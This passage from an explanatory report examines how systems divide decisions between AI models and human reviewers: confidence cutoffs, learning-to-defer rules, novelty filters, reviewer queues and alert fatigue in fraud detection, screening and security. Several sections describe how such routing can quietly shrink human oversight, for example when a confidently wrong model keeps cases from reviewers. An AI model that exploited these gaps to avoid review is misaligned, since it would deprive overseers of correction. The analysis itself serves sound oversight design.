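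A bank could measure c directly by planting old frauds with deliberately low scores among its alerts. It could also plant honest payments with high scores to see how often investigators trust a false alarm. Planting ten frauds a day among 1,000 alerts would add about 1% to the investigators' work. If investigators caught 40% of the planted frauds over 20 days, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Each of ten investigators would have seen only 20 of the frauds, so the margin for one investigator would be about 21 points. The bank would also need someone to play the cardholder, because investigators check alerts by telephone.

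Planted cases test reviewers only on known problems. After fraudsters change methods, investigators could catch every old fraud in the test and still miss the new ones. Adding the new frauds to the test would help, but the bank would have to discover them first.

### A second, independent reader

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reader helps most if they see neither the first reader's decision nor the model's advice.

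The July 2026 mammography study gives a sense of how much this might matter. Take its detection rates for the cancers that the AI tool missed, 71% for a reader alone and 39% for a reader with the tool. If two readers made independent errors, at least one of them would find:

- 63% of these cancers if both used the tool
- 82% if only one used it
- 92% if neither did

Two readers with the tool would thus catch fewer of these cancers than one reader without it. Real pairs would do worse than these figures suggest, since both readers tend to misread the same difficult images. The calculation covers only cancers that the tool misses. An aided reader may do better on cancers that the tool marks correctly, which is a reason to give the tool to one of the two readers.

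If either reader can recall a patient, false alarms rise as well. Two independent readers who each recall 10% of healthy women would together recall 19%, so a programme needs a third opinion or a discussion to settle disagreements. A second check also takes a lot of time. The bank would need ten more investigators, at 100 alerts each, to check all 1,000 alerts again. Rechecking only the alerts that the first investigator dismissed would save little work, because 840 of the 1,000 are genuine payments.

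Reviewers don't always seek a second opinion when it is optional. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to ask for a colleague's view when the AI disagreed with them. After the data change, two reviewers trained on the same old cases may also miss the same new ones.

### Automate the case or assist the person?

Another option is to stop giving reviewers cases where they make a good model's decisions worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes a way to identify those cases.

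Suppose an AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. If the estimate is calibrated and the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. The system should automate the cases where V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy and give the rest to people. The designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes, because V(x) already includes the effects of bias and low effort. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever the rest of the system does.

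To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 online participants judge whether statements were true or false. Each judged 30 statements, drawn at random from a database of labelled claims based on Wikipedia. Participants earned more for accurate answers and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and had no internet access.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Estimated accuracy of a person who sees it | Accuracy of the AI alone | Better choice |
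|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | Automate |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | Assist a person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | Automate |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues call this "under-response" and attribute it mostly to participants' overconfidence. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. They estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas getting people to give the AI's estimate its proper weight would add only 0.1. Earlier work by Agarwal and others found that radiologists, by contrast, gave too little weight to the AI.

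Participants also put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 1 of being true than when it gave a probability of 0.5, but this made their own information only slightly less accurate.

A second experiment compared five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

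| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No AI estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three average probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, people otherwise | AI's exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, people otherwise | Only the average for such cases | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

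The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people added 1.6 percentage points under the best arrangement. The last two rows do not differ significantly. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, its exact estimates on the others added almost nothing to accuracy, which fits Bondi and colleagues' finding that tentative answers are of little use.

People can follow a good adviser less often than they should overall and still be misled when it is wrong, so under-response is compatible with the automation bias found among mammogram readers. The fact-checkers could also look up the answer, which a radiologist reading a scan cannot do.

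Agarwal and colleagues used the same V to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would still assign 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

All these results depend on calibrated estimates. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the AI as the data slowly change, but this requires recent outcomes, and they did not test a shift. Suppose that after a shift, only 57% of the statements to which the AI gives a probability of 0.81 are true. The system would keep automating them and be right 57% of the time. People who knew the correct probability would be right about 64% of the time, but the system would not send them these statements. If it sent them the statements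 with the 0.81 estimate, their tendency to give too little weight to confident AI predictions might help.

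## Which cases should be sent to a person?

A case should go to a person if the person is more likely than the model to decide it correctly, by enough to justify the review. The system can only use past cases to estimate how likely each is to be right. If the data change and those estimates aren't updated, the system may leave the model to decide cases that reviewers would have handled better.

### A cutoff on the model's confidence

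The oldest answer is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing a case to a person costs c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, deciding automatically costs 1 − p on average. Passing the case on is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, or in other words when

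p < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2 with two possible answers. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and sends everything in between to a person.

A bank would assign different costs to a missed fraud (F) and a wrongly blocked payment (G). Let R be the cost of a review. Approving a payment with fraud probability p costs pF on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)G. Review is the cheapest option when p lies between R/F and 1 − R/G. The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90 used earlier would therefore suit a bank for which a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a review and a wrongly blocked payment costs 10 times as much as a review.

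The rule works with inexact probabilities as long as they fall on the correct side of each threshold. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This gives some protection when the data change. In the shop where fraud quadrupled, payments scored 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90 had actual fraud probabilities of 0.18, 0.64 and 0.97, so a system with c = 0.2 would still treat all three correctly. But a payment scored 0.10 would have an actual fraud probability of 0.31, and the system would clear it without review.

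Larger errors in the probabilities lead to worse choices about which cases to refer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct a stable error, such as probabilities for "genuine" that are always too high, but someone has to reset them when the error changes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that the probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks.

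### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case sent to a person. But people are better at some cases than others, and the photographs the model failed on in Bondi and colleagues' experiment were also harder for people. *Learning to defer* replaces the fixed penalty with the person's chance of being wrong on that case.

Mou and colleagues give the standard form. Write h(x) for the model's answer to a case with features x, m for the person's answer and y for the truth. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The system should minimise the joint loss

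L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is the overall error rate, counting the model's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases sent to them.

Each case can be settled separately. If the system keeps a case, the lowest possible chance of error is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer. If it defers the case, the chance of error is 1 minus the person's chance of being right. The best rule picks the smaller of the two, so the system defers when

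P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The rule sends a case to a person when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If a review has its own cost, measured in errors, the person's chance must be higher by at least that amount.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on one payment and the reviewer has a 95% chance, while on another payment the model has a 60% chance and the reviewer 50%. Chow's rule with a cutoff of 0.8 leaves the first payment to the model and sends the second to the reviewer. Learning to defer sends the first to the reviewer and leaves the second to the model, which makes an error less likely on both. A reviewer can be more accurate than even the best possible model of the input x, because an investigator who phones the cardholder learns things that aren't in x.

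The number of errors is hard for a training algorithm to minimize directly because it doesn't change smoothly as the system is adjusted, so developers usually treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The system learns to score each answer and acts on the one with the highest score. During training, the algorithm raises the score of the true answer, and also the score of "defer" if the reviewer was right. Training therefore requires past cases with both a known outcome and a reviewer's decision.

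With several reviewers, the best rule compares the model with the reviewer most likely to be right on that case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the usual training method then distorts the accuracy estimates this comparison needs. If the model's chance of being right is 0.90 and each of three reviewers has a chance of 0.80, the method's ideal outputs are about 0.26 for the model's answer and 0.24 for each reviewer. These outputs rank the model and reviewers correctly, but nobody could check them directly against recent accuracy. Montreuil and colleagues propose estimating the model's probabilities and each reviewer's accuracy separately, which keeps both on their natural scale.

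### When a confident model is wrong

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are correct. Suppose a new kind of payment appears, and the model reports 0.95 confidence on each one but is right 60% of the time. Reviewers would be right 80% of the time, and the system has estimated this correctly. Because 0.95 is higher than 0.80, the system leaves the payments to the model, which gets 400 of every 1,000 wrong, where reviewers would have got 200 wrong. Chow's rule with a cutoff of 0.8 would also leave these payments to the model.

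Raising the cutoff to 0.96 would send these payments to reviewers, along with every familiar payment with a model score of 0.95. If the model is right on 95% of the familiar ones and reviewers on 80%, sending a familiar payment to a reviewer loses 0.15 of a correct decision on average, and sending a new one gains 0.20. The higher cutoff helps only if new payments make up more than 43% (0.15 / 0.35) of the payments at that score.

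The system's estimate of the reviewers' accuracy can also be out of date. If the estimate for the new payments is 0.97 but their true accuracy is 0.50, the system sends them cases that even the faulty model would have decided more accurately.

This problem doesn't arise when a model's confidence falls in step with its accuracy, because both rules then send more cases to people without any adjustment. The remedies are for models that stay confident as their accuracy falls, so they have to use information other than the model's confidence.

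### Comparing new cases with old ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold an answer. *Ambiguity rejection* applies where the model can't recover the relationship between features and outcome, for example because some honest and fraudulent payments have the same features. *Novelty rejection* applies to a case unlike anything in the training data, which might come from a broken sensor, an attacker or a change in the population. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity but can miss novel cases, because a model can report high confidence on a case far from its training data.

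The simplest novelty test is a filter placed before the model. It measures how similar each case is to the training cases and sends the case to a person if the similarity is too low. Hendrickx and colleagues list among its advantages that an organisation can add it to an existing model of any type and that the reason for each rejection is clear. But the filter has no information about where the model makes mistakes, so it may send people unusual cases that the model handles well and leave the model ordinary-looking cases that it gets wrong.

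Transcend, a system for malware detectors that Jordaney and colleagues presented in 2017, uses more information from the detector. When a detector labels an app harmless, Transcend uses a measure based on the detector itself to score how poorly the app fits with past harmless apps. It then counts how many of those past apps fit at least as poorly. If 4 out of 1,000 did, the app's p-value for "harmless" is 0.004. If the p-value is below a threshold set for that class, Transcend rejects the detector's answer and can pass the app to an analyst.

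This can catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. A model's probabilities for "harmless" and "malware" must add up to 1, so an app that resembles neither class may still get 0.95 for one of them. The p-values don't have to add up to 1, so both can be low. But malware that imitates harmless apps closely enough will fit that class well and won't be flagged for review.

Neither approach can detect pure concept drift, because neither uses the true outcome of the new case. For example, when thieves test stolen cards with small subscription payments, the amounts and merchants are still ordinary, so a novelty filter treats these payments as it did last year, when nearly all such payments were honest. If the mix of payments hasn't changed, the filter also flags the same share as before, so counting its warnings doesn't reveal the drift either. Malware researchers often use "concept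 drift" to mean the arrival of new malware families, which do tend to look different from earlier ones. A method that detects this kind of drift may therefore miss pure concept drift.

### A novelty test in front of the router

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, combined a novelty filter with learning to defer. They studied decisions such as whether to send a customer a coupon, where the records show only the result of the action taken. To learn from such records, they gave more weight to rarely chosen actions. If staff sent coupons to 20% of customers of a certain kind, each customer who received one counts five times when the algorithm estimates the results of sending coupons.

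One study trained the model together with a router, which assigns each case to the model or a person. To handle changes in the mix of cases (covariate shift), a filter before the router sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person, and the router assigns the rest. The model can still be the better choice on mildly unfamiliar cases, so the study used a small set of outcomes from after the change to decide how unfamiliar a case must be before the filter sends it to a person.

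The table shows total rewards from some of the tests. The total reward is roughly the value of all the decisions minus the cost of using people. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | People only | Model only | Router | Router with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, mild shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Artificial data, severe shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
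| Trained on handwritten digits, used on digits in street photographs | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Sentences from biomedical journals | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

In the last two tests, the filter kept the system from failing by sending every case to people. That is sensible when the model has stopped working, but it effectively switches off the automation. If each investigator can review 100 payments a day, the bank with 100,000 payments a day would need 1,000 investigators.

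The evidence for selective deferral is stronger under the severe artificial shift. People did worse than the model overall, but giving them the unfamiliar cases improved the system's performance by about 12%. Results varied widely between runs. Under the mild shift, the filter made no clear difference.

Gao and colleagues used real human answers, from five annotators, only for the journal sentences, and simulated the people in the other three tests. They created the shift in the journal sentences by dividing them unevenly between training and test data. For the digits, they drew each simulated person's accuracy at random between 40% and 80% and assumed it was the same for both kinds of image. That assumption is plausible for reading digits but may not hold for other tasks. In Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, unaided people were five points less accurate on the unfamiliar defendants.

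### Reviewers who change during the day

Deferral rules can also fail because the people change. Radiologists get tired during a shift, for instance, while a standard rule goes on using their average accuracy. Mou and colleagues make the reviewer's chance of being right depend on the time t, so that the system defers when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

A recurrent neural network estimates the left-hand side, carrying information forward from one case to the next. After each deferred case, the network can receive feedback on whether the reviewer was right.

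Their tests compared this system with standard learning to defer:

- On small pictures of animals and vehicles, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points.
- On chest X-rays, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for general patients and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency patients. The simulated radiologist tired over the working week, in a pattern taken from a study of fatigue that Mou and colleagues exaggerated to bring out differences between methods.
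- On tweets that might contain hate speech, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.35 points with three invented patterns of change.

Replaying the real answers of the three picture annotators also gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning when a reviewer usually does well or badly. Without feedback about the reviewer's recent answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points on the pictures. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points.

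Mou and colleagues assume that the task stays the same, which makes their method risky when the cases change too. Suppose reviewers were right on 90% of some group of payments and the model's confidence was 0.85, so the system sent those payments to the reviewers. A new kind of fraud then lowers the reviewers' accuracy to 75% and the model's to 60%, but the model's confidence stays at 0.85. The system would detect the reviewers' decline, respond as it would to tiredness, and give the payments to the model. Accuracy would fall to 60% instead of 75%. Mou and colleagues warn that their system can reduce human oversight when the model is making the errors.

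### Why a system that seldom defers learns little

A system can estimate its reviewers' accuracy only from the cases it sends them. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases a day and sends ten to reviewers. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, one day's results give an estimate with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 reviewed cases, or 25 days, and by then the reviewers or the cases may have changed again.

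A low estimate of a reviewer's accuracy can also perpetuate itself. After a few bad answers, the system defers to the reviewer less, so it collects less evidence that could correct the estimate. If it stops deferring altogether, the estimate never changes, and Mou and colleagues note that such a system can't detect when the reviewer's accuracy recovers. They suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. If reviewers are right 80% of the time and the model 95%, deferring a random 1% of cases lowers overall accuracy by only 0.15 points.

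*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores in this way. The system learns as cases arrive, while the skill and availability of the reviewers in its pool change, and its only feedback is whether the option it chose was right. It usually chooses the option that looks best, but sometimes it picks at random from all the options. The probability of a random pick starts at one half and falls to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

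The options for a random choice include the possible answers as well as the reviewers. With two answers and three reviewers, two in five random choices would therefore decide the case arbitrarily, which no hospital could accept. Choosing at random only among the reviewers would be easier to defend, but the mathematical guarantee covers the version that also picks answers at random. Under certain assumptions, that version's average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight, and the upper bound on the gap shrinks by a factor of ten when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. However, the best fixed rule may itself perform poorly after a large change in the data.

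Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news stories with three simulated experts, each of whom gradually lost skill in some topics and gained it in others. The method mostly consulted experts on stories they could classify. In another test, on small pictures degraded with random noise, the method was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a system that deferred to a random expert whenever the model's confidence was below 0.5. The experts' answers in that test came from real people, but the researchers added errors to them and kept each expert's skill constant.

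### Learning about one expert from another

Some of the same researchers tried to avoid random choices altogether. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a system that either makes a forecast at each step or pays for an expert's. They assume the system has past forecasts of the same quantities from every available expert. It uses these to learn which experts tend to go wrong together, and how that pattern differs between a few hidden "regimes", such as ordinary and unusual demand.

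In use, the system consults at most one expert at a time but updates its estimates for all of them. If, given what the system already knows, two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 within a regime, seeing one forecast removes 49% (0.7 squared) of the uncertainty about the other. The system can therefore keep updating its estimate for an expert who is away for a month by consulting the others.

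The researchers compared the method with eight others on data from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, measuring the total loss from forecast errors and consultation fees. The method's loss was 9.6% below that of the best competitor in Jena, but only 1% to 2% below in the other two cities. Consultation was free in Jena and Melbourne, so the system always consulted an expert and gained only by choosing the right one. In Delhi, where there was a fee, it consulted an expert on 8 of 472 occasions. When the researchers raised the fee in Jena from zero, the share of forecasts that came from an expert fell from 100% to zero.

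All four experts were simple regression models, which, unlike people, don't get tired or change their behaviour when they are being checked. The method also receives the true value after every forecast, whichever expert it used, and this is partly why it doesn't need random choices. A bank, by contrast, may wait weeks to learn that an approved payment was fraudulent.

The list of regimes comes from the archive and stays fixed after deployment. The method is therefore best suited to changes that have happened before, such as seasonal ones, and has no regime for a kind of fraud that nobody has yet recorded. Few organisations would have the archive, because it needs several reviewers' decisions on the same cases and organisations normally give each case to one reviewer. A bank could start one by mixing the same old payments into every investigator's queue.

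## What happens when a change produces more cases than reviewers can handle?

When a team has more cases to review than it can handle, cases wait, go through unreviewed, or get a more hurried check. Rules that route each case to whoever is more likely to decide it correctly usually apply a fixed penalty to each review. But when the team's size is fixed, each extra case also delays the cases that arrive after it.

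In the card example, ten investigators have just enough time to review the usual 1,000 alerts a day. If fraud doubles and alerts rise to about 1,160 a day, about 3,200 will be waiting for review after 20 days, which is more than three days' work.

### The price of a longer queue

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, include this delay in the decision to send a case to a person. They assume that cases arrive at random at an average rate λ. Each case has a risk score s between 0 and 1, which expresses how likely the model's decision is to be wrong. For example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.5 would have a high risk score, and one with a fraud score of 0.01 would have a low one. Each of the m reviewers finishes an average of μ cases a minute, and q cases are waiting or under review. The model's reliability θ switches at random between a normal state and one or more drift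 states, in which automating a case with the same risk score causes a larger loss on average.

Automating a case costs c_auto(s, θ), the expected cost of an error. Sending it to a reviewer costs a fee, c_h, and makes the queue one case longer. Let V(q, θ) be the lowest expected future cost, with later costs discounted, when there are q cases in the queue and the model is in state θ. The system should send the case to a reviewer when

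c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The difference in brackets is the penalty for adding one case to the queue. Because c_auto rises with s, the rule sets a single risk-score threshold for each combination of backlog and reliability state.

Wang and Rachev prove that this threshold never falls as the backlog grows. An extra case delays later arrivals until the queue next empties, and a long queue takes longer to empty. When the backlog is large, the system should therefore automate some cases it would have sent to a reviewer on a quiet day.

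In the simulation, drift doubles the average cost of an automated decision from 50s² to 100s². The review fee is 2.

| Cost of lengthening the queue by one case | Threshold in the normal state | Threshold during drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Drift affects the review threshold in two opposite ways. Errors do more harm, which favours a lower threshold and more review. But if the drift is likely to last, many more cases will soon need review, so each place in the queue becomes more valuable, which favours a higher threshold. If drift raises the penalty for lengthening the queue from 6 to 14, for example, the two effects cancel and the threshold stays at 0.40. If the penalty rose above 14, the system would review fewer cases just as the model got worse.

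Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold will not rise during drift if drift always raises the expected cost of automating a case by at least as much as it raises the cost of lengthening the queue. They consider this condition typical of fraud and healthcare, where missing a case costs far more than a delay. But the condition must hold at every risk score, and drift adds almost nothing to the expected cost of automating cases with scores near zero. The costs in their simulation therefore meet the condition only if drift never raises the cost of lengthening the queue. The threshold in the simulation still fell during drift, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

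### Enough reviewers on average

An organisation may also limit how much risk it accepts from automated decisions. In each reliability state, this limit sets a minimum number of cases that people must review per minute. Wang and Rachev average these minimums, weighting each state by the share of time the model spends in it. If the average is below the team's capacity, mμ, some policy can meet the limit and keep the expected queue finite, but no policy can do both if the average is above capacity.

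Suppose 10 cases arrive each minute. Normally 10% of them need review, but during drift 40% do, and drift lasts 20% of the time. The average need is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 cases a minute

A team that can review 2 cases a minute meets the long-run condition. During drift, however, 4 cases a minute join the queue and only 2 leave it. A 10-hour drift leaves 1,200 cases waiting. Once the drift ends, the team has spare capacity for only 1 case a minute, so it needs 20 hours to clear them.

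The table gives the result for drifts of different lengths if there is no random variation and the team works around the clock, taking cases in the order they arrive.

| Length of drift | Cases waiting at the end | Wait for the last of them | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 hours | 1,200 | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 days | 28,800 | 10 days | 20 days |

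All three meet the same long-run condition, as long as drift still takes up only 20% of the time. A manager can therefore use the condition to predict whether the queue will eventually shrink, but not how long people will wait.

Doubling the team's capacity to 4 cases a minute would prevent the backlog, but reviewers would then be busy only 40% of the time on average. The organisation could instead raise the threshold during drift so that only 2 cases a minute join the queue, but over ten hours it would automate 1,200 cases that exceed its risk limit. Random audits use the same reviewer capacity. If they took a tenth of it, the backlog would reach 1,320 cases and take 27.5 hours to clear.

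The long-run condition also depends on Wang and Rachev's assumption that drift ends and the model keeps returning to its normal state. This assumption suits a seasonal change or a brief attack. If fraudsters permanently change their methods and nobody updates the model, 4 cases a minute will need review from then on, and a team that can handle 2 a minute will never catch up.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, points out that limiting reviewers' working time does not stop the backlog from growing. By Little's law, the expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers finish cases, so the organisation must also control how many cases enter the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts and reaches a conclusion similar to Wang and Rachev's. The best policy is to leave more drafts unchecked as congestion makes reviewers'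 time more valuable, and to check more if a missed error would be serious or if review is good at finding errors.

### What the queueing model leaves out

Wang and Rachev tested their rule in a simulation of content moderation, with 10 posts a minute and five reviewers who could each check 1.2 posts a minute. They compared the rule with a fixed threshold and with a rule that responded to the queue but not to drift.

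| Rule | Average total cost | Average number of cases waiting or under review | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The fixed threshold is a weak comparison. Under it, an average of 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers must have been idle more than 95% of the time. A fixed threshold that gave them more work might have done much better, so the 55% saving is not a good estimate of what a real organisation would gain.

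The other two rules make a fairer comparison. Responding to drift cut severe errors by almost half but lowered total cost by only 3.5%. The simulated drifts lasted five minutes on average, so the queue could absorb them, but drift in a hospital or a bank may last for months.

The rule also depends on always being able to tell whether the model is in a drift state. Organisations often find this out late, and until then the rule would keep the higher threshold used in the normal state.

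The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they instead corrected 40% of the automated system's errors and left its correct decisions unchanged, a review would avoid only 40% of the expected cost of automation. With a cost of 6 for lengthening the queue, the threshold in the normal state would then rise from 0.40 to 0.63. Wang and Rachev suggest extending the model to reviewers who get slower or less accurate as the backlog grows.

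### Held payments that expire

Some decisions can't wait ten hours. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, completes a transfer in seconds, and the sender's bank cannot reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that lets the bank hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. In the paper's simulation, a held payment goes through if nobody has decided on it before the hold ends.

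In the earlier example, a 30-minute deadline would limit the backlog to 60 cases, because the team reviews 2 a minute. The backlog would reach 60 half an hour into the drift, and from then on half of the new cases would expire without a decision.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, instead requires the system to refuse any action that no operator can review while it could still be undone. This is safer when actions are dangerous, but it could block many honest payments. In one PixSim test, only about 6% of the payments held for review came from fraud victims.

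PixSim simulates about 1.08 million accounts. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts typically take six minutes per alert, refuse 50% to 85% of the frauds they see (depending on the type), and refuse 3% of honest payments.

Of the changes that cost nothing, rescheduling analysts made the largest difference. Under a rule with fixed thresholds, 52% of alerts expired when the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, compared with 2% when it scheduled the same number of hours to match when payments arrived.

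Zeimarani and colleagues also cut the team from six analysts to three. The fixed rule held payments above one threshold and automatically blocked those above a higher one. The queue-aware rule raised its threshold for holding payments as the queue grew, and never blocked a payment without a review.

| Analysts | Rule | Alerts that expired | Stolen value stopped before the victim's payment went through | Stolen value finally lost |
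|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fixed | 2% | 57% | 12% |
| 6 | Queue-aware | 1% | 52% | 22% |
| 3 | Fixed | 77% | 24% | 32% |
| 3 | Queue-aware | 12% | 40% | 31% |

With no intervention, victims lost 78% of the value. With six analysts, the fixed rule did clearly better than the queue-aware rule, partly because automatic blocks took none of the analysts' time. With three, victims lost about the same amount under either rule. An early set of runs suggested that the queue-aware rule would do better with four analysts, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

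The rules tied with three analysts, but they differed greatly in when they stopped the fraud. PixSim applies the same rule at every bank, so the fixed rule often caught stolen money when thieves tried to move it on from the first account. A single bank could not count on other banks to catch the money later, so the share of fraud stopped before the victim's payment went through is probably a better guide for it. The queue-aware rule stopped 40% by that point, compared with 24% for the fixed rule.

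Both rules coped when fraud became twice as common and nothing else changed. At five times the usual rate, they stopped no more than 16% of the stolen value before the victim's payment went through. The queue-aware rule failed because its threshold couldn't go above 0.999 and too many payments scored higher than that. It produced 1,405 alerts a day instead of about 900, and 56% of them expired.

A worse model can cause the same failure without any increase in fraud. When Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise that lowered the model's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.87, 99% of the queue-aware rule's alerts expired, and victims lost 75% of the value, almost as much as with no intervention. They lost 41% under a version that held a shrinking share of the highest-ranked payments, whatever their scores, and 31% under the fixed rule. A bank that wants its threshold to respond to the queue should therefore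 make sure the threshold can still reduce alerts when many scores are close to 1.

In the PixSim simulation, banks recovered 9.6% of disputed money, close to the official figure of 9.0% for 2025. But Zeimarani and colleagues had no measurements of how fast or accurate analysts are, so the results for different team sizes may not match what would happen at a real bank.

### Backlogs at a payments company and in computer security

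Real backlogs can last far longer than those in the simulations. Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 unprocessed alerts for suspicious transactions in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), which imposed a $40 million penalty, attributes the backlog partly to Block's failure to predict how a growing number of customers would affect alerts and staffing, and partly to new monitoring tools that raised more alerts.

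Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to recommend whether to report an alert to the authorities. In cases that led to a report between February 2021 and September 2022, on average, an investigation began 70 days after the alert and the company filed the report after 129 days. Some reports took more than a year. In its order, the regulator found that the delays allowed potentially illegal activity to continue. The regulator didn't state there whether the alerts had become less accurate, so the order is evidence about growth in the number of cases, not about a failing model.

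Computer security teams often receive more alerts than they can read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. Even on the quietest days, nine people working eight hours each would have had only 11 seconds per alert. From 2020, the centre handled some alerts automatically.

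Extra staff would not have solved the whole problem, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period were undetectable from these alerts. These figures come from a single research centre with an unusually open network, so they may differ elsewhere.

A full investigation takes much longer than 11 seconds. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one serious alert, and that the security centre it studied still had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after automatic filtering. Working eight hours without a break, an analyst could investigate 24 to 48 such alerts, so 300 a day would require 7 to 13 analysts. In a sample of 596 alerts, more than half had no precedent that could help an analyst judge them.

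Ndichu and colleagues define the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision. Organisations could track it alongside accuracy, because accuracy on completed reviews excludes the cases that nobody opened. Analysts with too many poor alerts start to suppress whole categories of alert or rely on the tool's own severity ratings. Relying on those ratings is particularly risky after a distribution shift, because they may have become wrong too.

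### Hospital alerts that nobody reads

Hospital pop-up alerts rarely form a queue, because clinicians must respond to them before continuing. When there are too many, clinicians dismiss them quickly, so a manager who looked only for a backlog would miss the problem. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 such alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each.

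*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share were repeats for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

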